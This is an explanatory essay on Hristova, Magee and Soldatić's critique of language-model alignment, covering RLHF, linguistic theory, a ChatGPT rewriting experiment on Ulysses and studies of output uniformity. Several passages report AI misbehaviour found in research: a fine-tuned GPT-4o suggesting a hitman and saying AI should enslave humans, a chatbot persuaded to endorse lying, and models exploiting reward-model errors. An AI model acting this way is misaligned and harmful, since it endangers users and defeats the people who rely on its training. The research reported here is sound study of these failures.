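# Hristova, Magee and Soldatić's "The Problem of Alignment": the critique and the replies

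## What the article argues and what it means by alignment

*The problem of alignment* (2024) is an article by Tsvetelina Hristova, Liam Magee and Karen Soldatic about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the effort to make them behave as people want, which engineers call alignment. Hristova, Magee and Soldatic think alignment is usually described too simply, as further training that corrects the faults a statistical model has after its initial training and moves it towards human values somebody has already settled. Their alternative draws on linguistics, psychoanalysis and the history of medicine, and it covers the people who write to chatbots as well as the chatbots.

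### The authors and the text

All three are humanities and social science scholars. Hristova works at the University of Southampton's Winchester School of Art, Magee at Western Sydney University's Institute for Culture and Society, and Soldatić in health equity and community wellbeing at Toronto Metropolitan University. They posted a preprint, also called *The Problem of Alignment* (2023), on 30 December 2023, thirteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The journal *AI & Society* received the manuscript three days later and accepted a revised version on 25 July 2024. That same month, Hristova and Magee (2024) briefly stated the aim in *The problem of alignment*, a conference paper for a session on language models and the language sciences. They wanted to show that old debates in linguistics can clarify what the training of machines is for. Hristova and colleagues' article appeared in the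 journal's March 2025 issue, and a year later the citation database Scopus listed five works citing it.

The Australian Research Council funded the article through a project called "Autonomy, Diversity & Disability: Everyday Practices of Technology". Disability is not a topic of the article, but the funding may help explain why a paper about chatbots turns to the history of medicine and to how institutions mark people as abnormal.

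The authors changed the order of the argument and some of its tone between preprint and publication. The preprint opens with their experiment on ChatGPT and then turns to the history of linguistics; the published text puts the history first. In the preprint's abstract, models "must be aligned with human values" so that they do not reproduce the biases of the text they learned from. The published abstract describes alignment as a set of mechanisms "to impose a normative model of morality". The authors also cut a three-part scheme from the introduction, although it is the clearest statement of what they mean by "alignment".

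### How engineers make a chatbot

A chatbot of the kind Hristova, Magee and Soldatić tested goes through two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model processes a very large amount of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Nobody has to grade its predictions, because the text itself supplies the right continuation. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but that is not the same as answering a question. In the OpenAI paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the objective of predicting the next token on a web page "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

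The second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for which the article relies on OpenAI's published method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, the texts that users send to a model, and the researchers trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a separate program, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, they had the language model answer new prompts, scored each answer with the reward model, and adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limited how far these adjustments could move the model's output from what it produced before this step.

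Ouyang and colleagues wanted answers to be helpful, honest and harmless. Nobody can directly observe what a model "believes", so instead of honesty they measured truthfulness, or whether the model's statements about the world are correct. The criteria can conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something dangerous. The researchers prioritized helpfulness during training, but told the contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

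Contractors preferred the answers of the biggest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, even though the second stage of training took less than a fiftieth of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Hristova and colleagues describe RLHF as human-made weights laid over a statistical distribution. This is a fair description of who contributes what, but it can mislead readers about the mechanism, because RLHF changes the same numbers that pretraining set rather than adding a separate layer of rules. On the whole, this helps their case, since their main complaint is that the correction is made in the same medium it is meant to correct.

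### What "alignment" covers

Hristova, Magee and Soldatić use "alignment" for any concern with "uncovering or imposing structural rules and control" on the relation between language and automation. This includes an engineer running RLHF, a linguist looking for rules behind word frequencies, a chatbot tidying up a page of fiction, and a user rewording a question until the answer improves.

The preprint divides this wide field into three levels. At the lowest, called syntactico-pragmatic, a model has to produce well-formed sentences that are relevant to what somebody asked. At the semantic level, its sentences have to correspond to the world. At the deontological level, which concerns duty, they have to be in some sense good.

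Ouyang and colleagues did not use these levels, but their tests include a failure at each one. When they asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it returned three more writing assignments in French and no story. The sentences are well formed but don't answer the request, presumably because one writing assignment often follows another on a web page. The semantic failure came when InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Its response accepted the premise and offered several theories, including that the sock helps the brain to come out of its altered state. The third failure is toxic text: when the researchers explicitly told InstructGPT to be toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

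In the preprint, the levels are nested. Whether AI can accord with human values is part of the question of whether a machine that manipulates symbols can accord with a world beyond them, which is itself part of the question of how any system of signs relates to what lies outside it. Both the preprint and the published article also make the point that progress on one level makes failure possible on the next. For example, a program has to be able to form sentences before it can mislead or insult anyone with them.

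"The Problem of Alignment" names perplexity as a measure of success at the lowest level, on the grounds that a well-aligned model does not surprise or perplex people with its output. But perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts existing text, not how readers react to what the model writes. A low score means that the model gave a high probability to what people had already written. The error matters little because the three levels do not depend on this measure.

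Whether InstructGPT's toxic reply counts as a failure of alignment depends on the technical sense of the word. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things an AI system might be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. Intentions and values matter most here. A system aligned with intentions does what its user means, not just what the user literally says. A system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, by the standards of a person or a society. The toxic reply does what the user intended but conflicts with most people's values.

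Technical researchers have not agreed on one of these. Gabriel argued that intentions are not enough, because they can be misinformed or malicious. *Position* (2024), a paper on "bidirectional" alignment between humans and AI, follows Gabriel and takes human values as the main goal. Ouyang and colleagues aimed at the user's intention and used helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as working tests of it. They said outright that they were not aligning a model with "human values" in any broad sense, and called the definition of alignment "a vague and confusing topic". The definition has not become much clearer since. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey, found 25 papers that treat alignment as fit to particular users, intents or contexts.

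Hristova and colleagues object to a "narrow and normative" definition of alignment in current technology and research. That description fits only some of the literature, and they do not cite Gabriel's paper, which had laid out the alternatives four years earlier. Still, in all six of Gabriel's options the machine adapts to people, while their wide sense of alignment also covers people adapting to the machine, which is what they most want to include.

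However, a definition broad enough to cover both training a model and rewording a question makes it easy to draw conclusions about one from findings about the other. A study of how people write prompts cannot by itself show what is wrong with RLHF.

### The four main claims

The authors do not number their claims, but four carry the argument.

- Alignment works on a single level. RLHF adjusts the probabilities of words, so the correction stays "one-dimensional" however many numerical dimensions the model has.
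- It is unclear from what outside standpoint anyone could correct a model. If all language reduces to numerical weights, including the language in which people state their values, the authors ask what "outside" remains to guide the correction, and whether it too would have to take numerical form.
- Correction treats the model as a patient. Engineers speak of "hallucination", a word nobody applies to a broken washing machine, and the authors compare the remedy with early medicine's attempts to normalise people whom doctors regarded as deviant.
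- Alignment changes how people write. Users shape their requests to suit what they think the machine responds to, while chatbots edit human prose towards whatever is easiest to transmit and understand.

The claims about levels, standpoint and patients depend on one another. If a model consists only of weights, then correcting it can only mean moving those weights, and moving them towards a preferred range looks much like pulling a deviant case back to the norm. The authors draw on structural linguistics, the study of language as a system of rules and contrasts, for this part of the argument. The claim about writing rests on different evidence, chiefly the prompts that users share online and an experiment in which ChatGPT rewrites the opening of Joyce's *Ulysses*, and it could be true even if the other claims were false. The authors end on this claim, writing that steering language use has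 "the most profound effects" on how language, mind and technology relate.

### The "automated subject"

Magee had described chatbots in clinical terms before. In *Structured Like a Language Model*, Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) asked what sort of "automated subject" a language model might be, and presented InstructGPT as a psychoanalytic case history. They matched parts of the software to Freud's parts of the mind. In their scheme, the pretrained network, with all it has absorbed from the internet, is the unconscious. RLHF is the superego, the inner censor that represses forbidden wishes. The interface, the prompts and OpenAI's live content filters together form the ego, which has to settle on a reply.

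They then interviewed three bots running on InstructGPT, after instructing one to be helpful, one to be truthful and one to avoid harm. The truthful bot, which they named Ali, at first ruled out deception in every scenario. After a series of hypothetical questions, it agreed that a chatbot might ethically lie and added that the greater good would justify the means, a reason the interviewers had not suggested. Magee and colleagues read this as transference, in which the bot's commitment shifts from the rules of its training to the person in the conversation. A simpler reading is that the model agreed too readily with whoever was talking to it. The interviewers noted that their wording was leading, and the exchange fits both readings.

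The peer-reviewed version, *Structured like a language model* (2023), appeared in *Big Data & Society*. Hristova and colleagues cite it for the view that subjects without bodies and biographies are not properly subjects, and they adopt its phrase "automated subject". The two works are in some tension, though. Magee and colleagues found a "neurotic" structure in a chatbot and something closer to psychosis beneath it. Two years later, Magee and two new co-authors faulted the language of alignment for turning the model into a pathological subject. Magee could reply that the earlier paper called its projection "counterfactual and intentional" and set aside any suggestion of sentience. Engineers who say "hallucination" give no such warning, but they may not be thinking of the model as ill either.

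### What the authors do not claim

In their conclusion, Hristova and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models are flawed or "that alignment efforts are misguided". They object that the usual characterisation of the problem "appears simplified". The preprint contains the same disclaimer, so they did not add it to satisfy reviewers, and it should guide how readers interpret harsher phrases elsewhere, such as "techno-moralistic exercise", which they added in revision. They also accept that models may come closer to human structures of meaning as designs evolve. They do not offer a different training method or a test of whether a richer description of the problem leads to better-behaved models.

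Hristova, Magee and Soldatić also do not assess catastrophic risk, the possibility that highly capable AI escapes human control with disastrous results. They mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of task) once, in a comment on a survey of evaluation methods. There they see a threat that machine values may one day hold humans to account, but they do not develop the point. Ouyang and colleagues, whose RLHF paper they rely on, similarly acknowledged that work on existing models does not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones. Accepting all four of the article's claims therefore gives a reader no reason to think the catastrophic risk is unreal.

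## Structure, probability and the lack of an outside standpoint

The claims that alignment works on one level and that it lacks an outside standpoint depend on an older dispute in linguistics about whether counting what people say can reveal the rules of a language. Hristova and colleagues draw on Soviet researchers who thought counting would help, and on John Searle, Noam Chomsky and Julia Kristeva, who each thought it would miss something essential.

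### Saussure and the Moscow School

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure separated *langue*, the system of rules and vocabulary that speakers share, from *parole*, the particular things they say or write. Someone who wrote down every sentence spoken in Geneva for a year would have a record of parole, but it is less obvious whether they would also have langue.

The Moscow School, established in 1956, brought together linguists such as Isaak Revzin and mathematicians such as Olga Kulagina. They had practical aims, including machine translation, information retrieval, a device that would type out speech, and clearer transmission by telephone and radio. Probability matters on a noisy telephone line because a listener who knows which sounds usually follow others can fill in the missing ones.

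Mark Dolukhanov, whose 1955 work on transmission Hristova and colleagues discuss alongside the School, proposed using the frequencies of speech sounds in this way. But he also held that the receiver has implicit knowledge of the language's rules. These rules limit which combinations can occur, and researchers infer them from the combinations that do.

In 1958 the linguist Lev Zinder distinguished two reasons why some words tend to occur together. One is grammar. A Russian adjective must agree with its noun in gender, case and number, so some endings are much more likely than others. The other is meaning, as in "red flag" or "starry night", and this kind of probability is much harder to establish. Zinder and Nikolai Andreev later added "speech probability" to Saussure's scheme, partly to account for the habits of particular authors and occupations within a shared language.

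Predicting the next token is a similar project on a far larger scale, and Hristova and colleagues accept that in one sense language models "realise the ambitions of the Moscow School". But they caution that a model learns whatever structure helps it predict text, which may have little to do with the structure people use. They see a closer match in hybrid systems that combine a neural network with an explicit store of facts and rules.

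The Moscow School is hard to cite in support of the claim that a statistical model has no structure. If rules limit which combinations occur, then the frequencies carry information about the rules, and a program that predicts text well has probably learned some of it. The argument against models therefore has to come from the later thinkers.

### Searle, Chomsky and Kristeva

In 1980 Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. The person follows the rules to answer notes passed in in Chinese, and the people outside believe they are talking to someone who understands Chinese. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding, no matter how good the replies are.

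In 1957 Chomsky argued that grammar is an abstract system of rules, independent of meaning, and that probabilistic models give little insight into how sentences are built. On this account, people form sentences from units such as noun phrases and verb phrases, whereas a model puts a verb after a subject because a verb usually came next in its training text.

Kristeva, a literary theorist and psychoanalyst, distinguished two parts of the speaker. The *semiotic* consists of bodily drives and feelings, which begin in an infant's relation to its mother. The *symbolic* is speech that follows rules. A baby's cry for the breast expresses a need that remains after the child learns to talk, and in Kristeva's view that need continues to shape how the adult speaks. A model trained on text has had no infancy in which such needs could form.

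Hristova and colleagues fairly say that Searle, Chomsky and Kristeva all believe in a layer of language beneath communication, but the three layers are very different. Searle's room contains only rules, so giving a language model a perfect grammar would not answer his objection, though it would partly answer Chomsky's. Kristeva's point is about having a body, so no discovery about grammar bears on it.

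### The argument in steps

The authors do not set out their argument formally, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. A language model learns which tokens are probable, and nobody gives it any structure.
2. Alignment training only adjusts those probabilities.
3. What people mean depends on bodies, desires and social life, which extend beyond language.
4. Alignment therefore stays "one-dimensional", on the same level as the thing it corrects.

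By "one-dimensional" the authors mean that all of a model's numbers serve a single purpose and answer to a single standard.

### What RLHF adjusts

The claim that alignment only adjusts probabilities has a mathematical basis. RLHF trades reward against a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier output, and a derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the ideal result of this trade-off for any prompt:

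new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, one divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the old model.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their total, about 2.15, gives the new probabilities.

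| Answer | Old probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 28% | 7% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 38% | 27% |
| C | 10% | 2 | 34% | 66% |

With β = 1, the best answer, C, is less likely than B because its old probability was so much lower. Halving β makes C much more likely than B, and at β = 0.1 C has more than 99.9 percent of the probability. But an answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β shrinks towards zero, the model concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those with a nonzero probability under the old model.

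So Hristova and colleagues are right about the goal of RLHF, which is to reweight what pretraining has made possible. The formula is an ideal, though, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) warns that many practical algorithms only approximate it. The formula also describes only the network's answers, not how the network changes to produce them. The same weights produce every answer, so training cannot adjust each one separately. Training on one kind of prompt therefore affects answers to other kinds, and which ones it affects depends on what the network has already learned.

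### Do models have structure?

Hristova, Magee and Soldatić give two answers to the question of whether language models contain structure. In their discussion of the Moscow School, they write that "latent structure does emerge" in the models. A few pages later, they refer to "the absence of structure in these models" and say that a model has no record of which tokens are nouns or verbs. They also mention a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, in which a program trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello learned to predict legal moves. They report that the experiment asked whether the program had formed an internal model of the board, but they leave out the finding that it had.

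There is now a great deal of evidence on grammar. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in the type of model behind ChatGPT. Many of the studies used probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. Of 147 such studies, 85 percent recovered syntactic information, as did 79 percent of the 140 studies that examined the models' internal mechanisms.

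The models did best on formal matters such as agreement and worse on tasks that involve both grammar and meaning, such as working out what a pronoun can refer to. Graichen and colleagues also note that journals favour positive results, that 69 percent of the articles covered only English, and that only 19 percent of the methods intervened on a model to see whether it uses the information. In one such intervention, a 2024 study by Ferrando and Costa-Jussà shifted a model's internal activity on Spanish sentences towards its activity on English ones, which flipped the verb it predicted between singular and plural.

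*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) is an almost direct test of the remark about nouns and verbs. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features, on the model Llama-3-8B. Of about 130,000 features, 498 were enough to identify parts of speech with close to 88 percent accuracy, nearly as well as the full set. When the researchers replaced those features with random ones, accuracy fell to 24 percent.

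But there was no single "noun" feature. Each category corresponded to a group of features, and the groups overlapped, especially for words like "drink", which can be a noun or a verb. This fits the authors' suggestion that a model may mix up distinctions that people keep apart. A classifier did equally well on the model's first layer, which represents each token before taking the surrounding sentence into account, so much of the information seems to be about words in general and not their role in a particular sentence. Bondielli and colleagues add that their results show that the features predict parts of speech, but not that the model uses those features. Even so, it is no longer reasonable to say that a model has no record of nouns and verbs.

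A different kind of structure matters more for alignment. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity in each role. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles. The main dimension ran from fantastical characters to ones resembling the helpful assistant that developers train a chatbot to be. Pushing a model's activity away from the assistant end made the model more likely to take on other identities.

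Lu and colleagues could examine the pretrained version of only one model, and they found that its dimensions were nearly identical to those of the aligned version. They used text that the aligned version had written, so this does not show that the pretrained model would play the roles in the same way. But it suggests that alignment training selects a character from a range established in pretraining. That is still a change in probabilities, but it is hard to describe as a change only to the odds of individual words.

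### A small change with wide effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The examples contained no cruelty and no opinions about AI. After the training, however, the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0 percent before the training. When a user was tired of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and it also asserted that AI should enslave humans.

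In one control, Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same flawed code, but with the user explicitly asking for it, for instance for teaching. This model did not show similar misalignment. Since the code was the same, the difference must come from what it implied about the assistant writing it. They also produced the misalignment in a pretrained model that had never had alignment training.

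Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the popular explanation that such a model has acquired an evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the original model's internal activity predicted where the misalignment would appear. Questions closer to the training data in that internal space tended to get more evil answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Changing only the format of the data, from advice to code or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half.

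Li and colleagues also looked for a single direction of "misalignment" inside the models. The directions they found after training on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice were similar, but the one from insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one.

These experiments trained models on examples rather than with RLHF, but they show what can happen when training adjusts the probabilities of a narrow set of answers. On either explanation, the result depends on structure the model had already learned. The first step of the argument should therefore say that nobody labels the structure, but models learn a good deal of it, and alignment training relies on it. Whether it resembles the structure of human thought remains open, as the authors say.

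They also consider whether a different design could supply what they think is missing. They mistakenly describe a "mixture of experts", which GPT-4 was rumoured to use, as something like an inner voice, or a sequence of GPTs checking one another's outputs. In a mixture of experts, a small component sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks and combines their results, mainly to save computation, and no subnetwork checks another's output. But their argument that more neural networks do not add a new kind of level does not need this example. Whether it holds depends on what networks can learn, not on how many there are.

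### Many considerations on one scale

"One-dimensional" describes the reward better than it describes the model. A contractor who ranks two answers may think about accuracy, tone and danger at once, and a single score can reflect all of these, but it cannot keep them separate. In the RLHF formula, the odds between two answers change only through the difference in their scores, so if a curt but accurate answer and a kind but slightly wrong one both score 1, RLHF leaves the odds between them where pretraining set them. The formula cannot settle the moral question of whether honesty and kindness should be traded against each other at all.

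In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) gives this worry a firmer basis than psychoanalysis does, arguing that any objective a programmer writes down for a machine is a proxy that captures only a subset of what people value. On this view, robust alignment requires communication in language, because language lets people explain their goals as precisely as they need to. This supports Hristova and colleagues' claim that a single score captures too little, but it does not imply that models lack structure.

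Corrections also don't all have to pass through a single score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers persona vectors, which researchers obtain by comparing a model's average internal activity when it shows a trait with its activity when it does not. They can then add or subtract the difference while the model runs, one trait at a time and without retraining. But this would not satisfy Hristova, Magee and Soldatić, because a persona vector is still made of numbers.

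### Where correction comes from

Here the paper's question about an "outside" becomes a dilemma. Values can steer a model only if they are put into numerical form, but then they seem to become the same kind of thing they were supposed to correct, and it is unclear what standpoint the correction is made from.

The difficulty comes from confusing how a standard is stored with where it comes from. A thermostat stores a household's preferred temperature as a number, but the people who live there choose the number, and they can tell when it is wrong because they feel cold. In RLHF, the scores come from contractors who read the answers. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* makes the same point in technical terms, since its mathematics is identical whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check that an answer is correct.

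Engineers also routinely talk about errors in a reward model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, training without the penalty for moving away from the old model can settle on a few answers that score highly only because the reward model is mistaken. A reward model can only be mistaken if people have actual preferences for it to get wrong.

Hristova and colleagues blur this difference when they use perplexity as a measure of alignment. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token of an existing text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity compares a model with a text, whereas RLHF compares a model's answers with people's judgements. They use perplexity to illustrate a gap between what is statistically normal and what a company wants, but the contractors' rankings would have illustrated it better.

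The premise that all language reduces to numerical weights is also weaker than it looks. Models can produce sentences about justice from weights, but it does not follow that a person's commitment to justice consists of weights.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, deny that values have to come from outside. They argue that a concept such as fairness consists of its relations to other things that people say and do. A model trained on human text has learned many of those relations, so in their view it grasps morality "in concept" before any alignment training. But a model can grasp a concept without acting on it. It can use what it has learned about harm to give cruel advice as well as kind advice, and somebody still has to decide which it should give.

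A more modest version of the dilemma still holds. The people who judge a model are outside the model but not outside language or society, and their judgements reflect the habits of both. Correction is still possible, but this is a reason to ask who the judges are and who chose them.

### Human and automated subjects

The remaining step, that human meaning depends on bodies and social life, relies most on Kristeva and less on Searle. Yet in their conclusion Hristova and colleagues call theories of this kind "heavily anthropocentric", naming Searle, Chomsky, Kristeva and even Dolukhanov, because such theories assume a self-contained individual whose inner structure produces meaning. The charge fits Kristeva badly, since they had stressed earlier that she sees the speaker as always divided.

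The argument needs some of these thinkers' beliefs to be true, so it would not be enough for Hristova, Magee and Soldatić to reply that they were only reporting them. If meaning does not depend on an inner life that models lack, the step from "alignment adjusts probabilities" to "alignment misses what matters" loses its main support.

In *The Subject of AI*, Black and Johanssen (2025) object from within psychoanalysis to the earlier paper by Magee and colleagues on the "automated subject". They follow Jacques Lacan, the French psychoanalyst who also influenced Kristeva. For Lacan, a person becomes a subject by being born into an existing language and set of rules, through early experience, conflict and repression. Black and Johanssen argue that none of this applies to AI, so asking what sort of subject a chatbot is is unproductive.

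Black and Johanssen would rather study the relation between chatbots and their users. One of their examples is Liv, a Meta chatbot that described itself to the journalist Karen Attiah as "black, queer and proud" after claiming Italian American roots to another user. They treat the exchange as evidence about what the user and the bot's makers wanted, not about an identity the bot might have. In Lacan's terms, people treat ChatGPT as the "big Other", an imagined authority that is supposed to have the answers.

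The objection applies to Hristova and colleagues to the extent that they adopt the phrase "automated subject". It applies less to their conclusion, where they shift their focus from consciousness to relations between users and models. Black and Johanssen recommend much the same shift. Of the article's four claims, the one about how chatbots change people's writing fits this shift best.

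## How models and users change language: the Ulysses test and prompting

To find out what an aligned model treats as an anomaly, Hristova and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, repeatedly rewrite the opening of James Joyce's *Ulysses*. They chose Joyce because his prose deliberately breaks conventions, which also interested Kristeva.

### Anomalies and norms

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that deviance helps maintain social rules, because people restate a rule when they react to someone who breaks it. Corrections are therefore evidence of the rules behind them. For example, someone who compares a newspaper's drafts with its printed pages can work out its rules about slang without seeing the style guide. Hristova and colleagues hoped to learn ChatGPT's rules in the same way, since OpenAI keeps its data and algorithms secret.

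The linguist Roman Jakobson described two patterns of aphasia, a disorder of speech. Some patients cannot combine words properly, and their sentences become a "word heap". Others cannot select the right word and use general ones such as "thing" instead.

The artist and writer Hito Steyerl suspects that AI models present the average as the norm. Hristova, Magee and Soldatić qualify this by noting that a model outputs likely tokens, not averages, and that engineers work hard to suppress some likely output because people find it offensive. So a chatbot reflects at least two norms: what is common in its training text and what its makers will accept.

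### What happened to Buck Mulligan

Hristova, Magee and Soldatić also tried *Finnegans Wake*, but ChatGPT recognised it at once and treated it as a classic. For *Ulysses*, they asked ChatGPT to "redact" the passage "in accordance with the rules of textual output originally assigned to you". They then asked for a list of the changes, fed the new version back in, and repeated both requests. They stopped when ChatGPT replied that the text needed no more changes or when two versions in a row were nearly the same.

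ChatGPT replaced the name Buck Mulligan with "Person A", then "Entity A", "Entity", "Being" and finally "[Entity]". In the first round it also replaced a line from the Latin Mass with "[Quote]", and in its list of changes it described names and quotations as "sensitive information". Later rounds made the action vaguer. Mulligan "held the bowl aloft", then "held the object aloft", then "lifted an object". By the end, he "emanated from a location, in control of an element containing two sub-elements". The sub-elements had been a mirror and a razor.

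Hristova, Magee and Soldatić then asked ChatGPT to make the stripped text more creative, like literary fiction. In one version, a pirate called Captain Thorn twirls an orb with two crystals in it. In another, a spectral figure commands fire in an ancient forest, and in a third, a phantom raises a lantern at a lighthouse. All of them keep the basic events of the scene, in which someone appears, lifts something, speaks, pauses and calls out "Forward".

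Hristova and colleagues compare the drift towards general words to Jakobson's disorder of selection. They suggest that ChatGPT wrote about pirates and ghosts because stories about them are common on the internet, and they take the coherence of each story as a sign of underlying structure. They think alignment favours efficient communication and removes ambiguity and redundancy. But the stripped passage is a poor example of efficiency, because it is hard to understand and barely shorter than Joyce's.

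### Did ChatGPT simply obey?

A simpler explanation is that the model took "redact" to mean removing sensitive information from a document, which is a more common meaning than "edit". Replacing names with "Person A" is what a lawyer might do to a court file, and the mention of originally assigned rules also points towards privacy policies. Repeated requests could explain the rest, because once the names are gone, the model can only comply by removing something else. A model's description of its own edits is not reliable evidence of their cause, but here it fits the ordinary meaning of the instruction.

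The second half of the experiment supports this explanation. Hristova, Magee and Soldatić changed only the text and the instruction. When they asked for creativity, the same model, with the same alignment training, added cloaks, storms and incantations.

In the preprint, Hristova and colleagues explain that they kept the first prompt vague to see what ChatGPT would pick out as substandard. In the published version, they add that vagueness imitates casual use. However, few casual users ask a chatbot to redact a novel by its original rules.

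Hristova, Magee and Soldatić also give few details of the test. They describe one passage in detail, do not say how many runs they did, and do not compare ChatGPT with an unaligned model. Some phrases they quote from the intermediate rounds come from a part of the scene they do not print. In both the preprint and the journal, the "fantasy" and "sorcery" stories are identical to each other, word for word. Either GPT-4 repeated itself exactly or somebody pasted the same text twice, and the authors do not comment on the repetition. They warn that the outputs are partly random and so cannot be replicated exactly, but that is a reason to run each prompt many times and count the results.

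A better test would compare "edit", "improve" and "redact" on the pretrained and aligned versions of one model. Pretrained models do not follow instructions reliably, so the researchers would first show both versions a few pairs of original and edited passages. They would need repeated runs, human editors for comparison, and many passages, some of them unpublished so that the model could not have memorised them. If the aligned version made prose more general than the pretrained version and the human editors did, even when told to "edit", that would be good evidence for the paper's reading. If it did so only when told to "redact", the verb would be the cause.

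### Does alignment make text more uniform?

Other researchers have since carried out parts of such a test. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in content, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

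Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a score of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Using the original data, they looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20 to 32 percent of them also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

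Models overwhelmingly compare time to a river, but people have done so since Heraclitus, and there is still no human baseline to compare the models with. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but abandoned the data because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

Jiang and colleagues did not try to establish whether pretraining or alignment causes the similarity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) comes much closer, because it compares the pretrained version of the model Olmo 3 with versions saved after each later stage of training. The researchers generated 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

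| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | Training on preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came from imitation, before any training on preferences. The Think model lost the most at that stage, and its examples came from only two other models, so Karouzos and colleagues think the breadth of the data matters a great deal. Reinforcement learning alone caused little loss, but in these runs it mostly rewarded success on tasks such as mathematics and code rather than human approval, so the results do not rule out RLHF as a cause.

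In creative writing, the pretrained model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, and the aligned models' stories were about as varied as 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the aligned models' stories more than 97 percent of the time. Alignment made the stories more alike but their words more varied, with Think's stories scoring 0.80 on a scale of lexical variety and the pretrained model's 0.23. This is good evidence that alignment can narrow what a model writes, though it comes from one family of fairly small models. This pattern does not look much like Jakobson's disorder.

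### A preference for the familiar

One proposed cause is typicality bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text to novel alternatives, and that the model learns this preference.

The RLHF formula shows how this could narrow a model's output. If the reward includes a bonus for familiarity equal to α times the logarithm of an answer's old probability, the formula raises each old probability to the power 1 + α/β. For example, three equally good answers might have old probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their total gives new probabilities of 78, 20 and 2 percent, so the most familiar answer has gained only because it was familiar.

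This is a possible mechanism for what Steyerl suspected, though it starts with human taste rather than the use of numbers. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists it alongside other proposed causes, and it cannot explain why Olmo 3 lost so much variety while imitating examples.

A study of AI fiction is directly relevant to Hristova, Magee and Soldatić's guess about internet genres. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using prompts as plain as "Write a story". More than half included a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias. "Lighthouse" appeared about 3,000 times per million words, compared with about 5 in a sample of fiction from the web.

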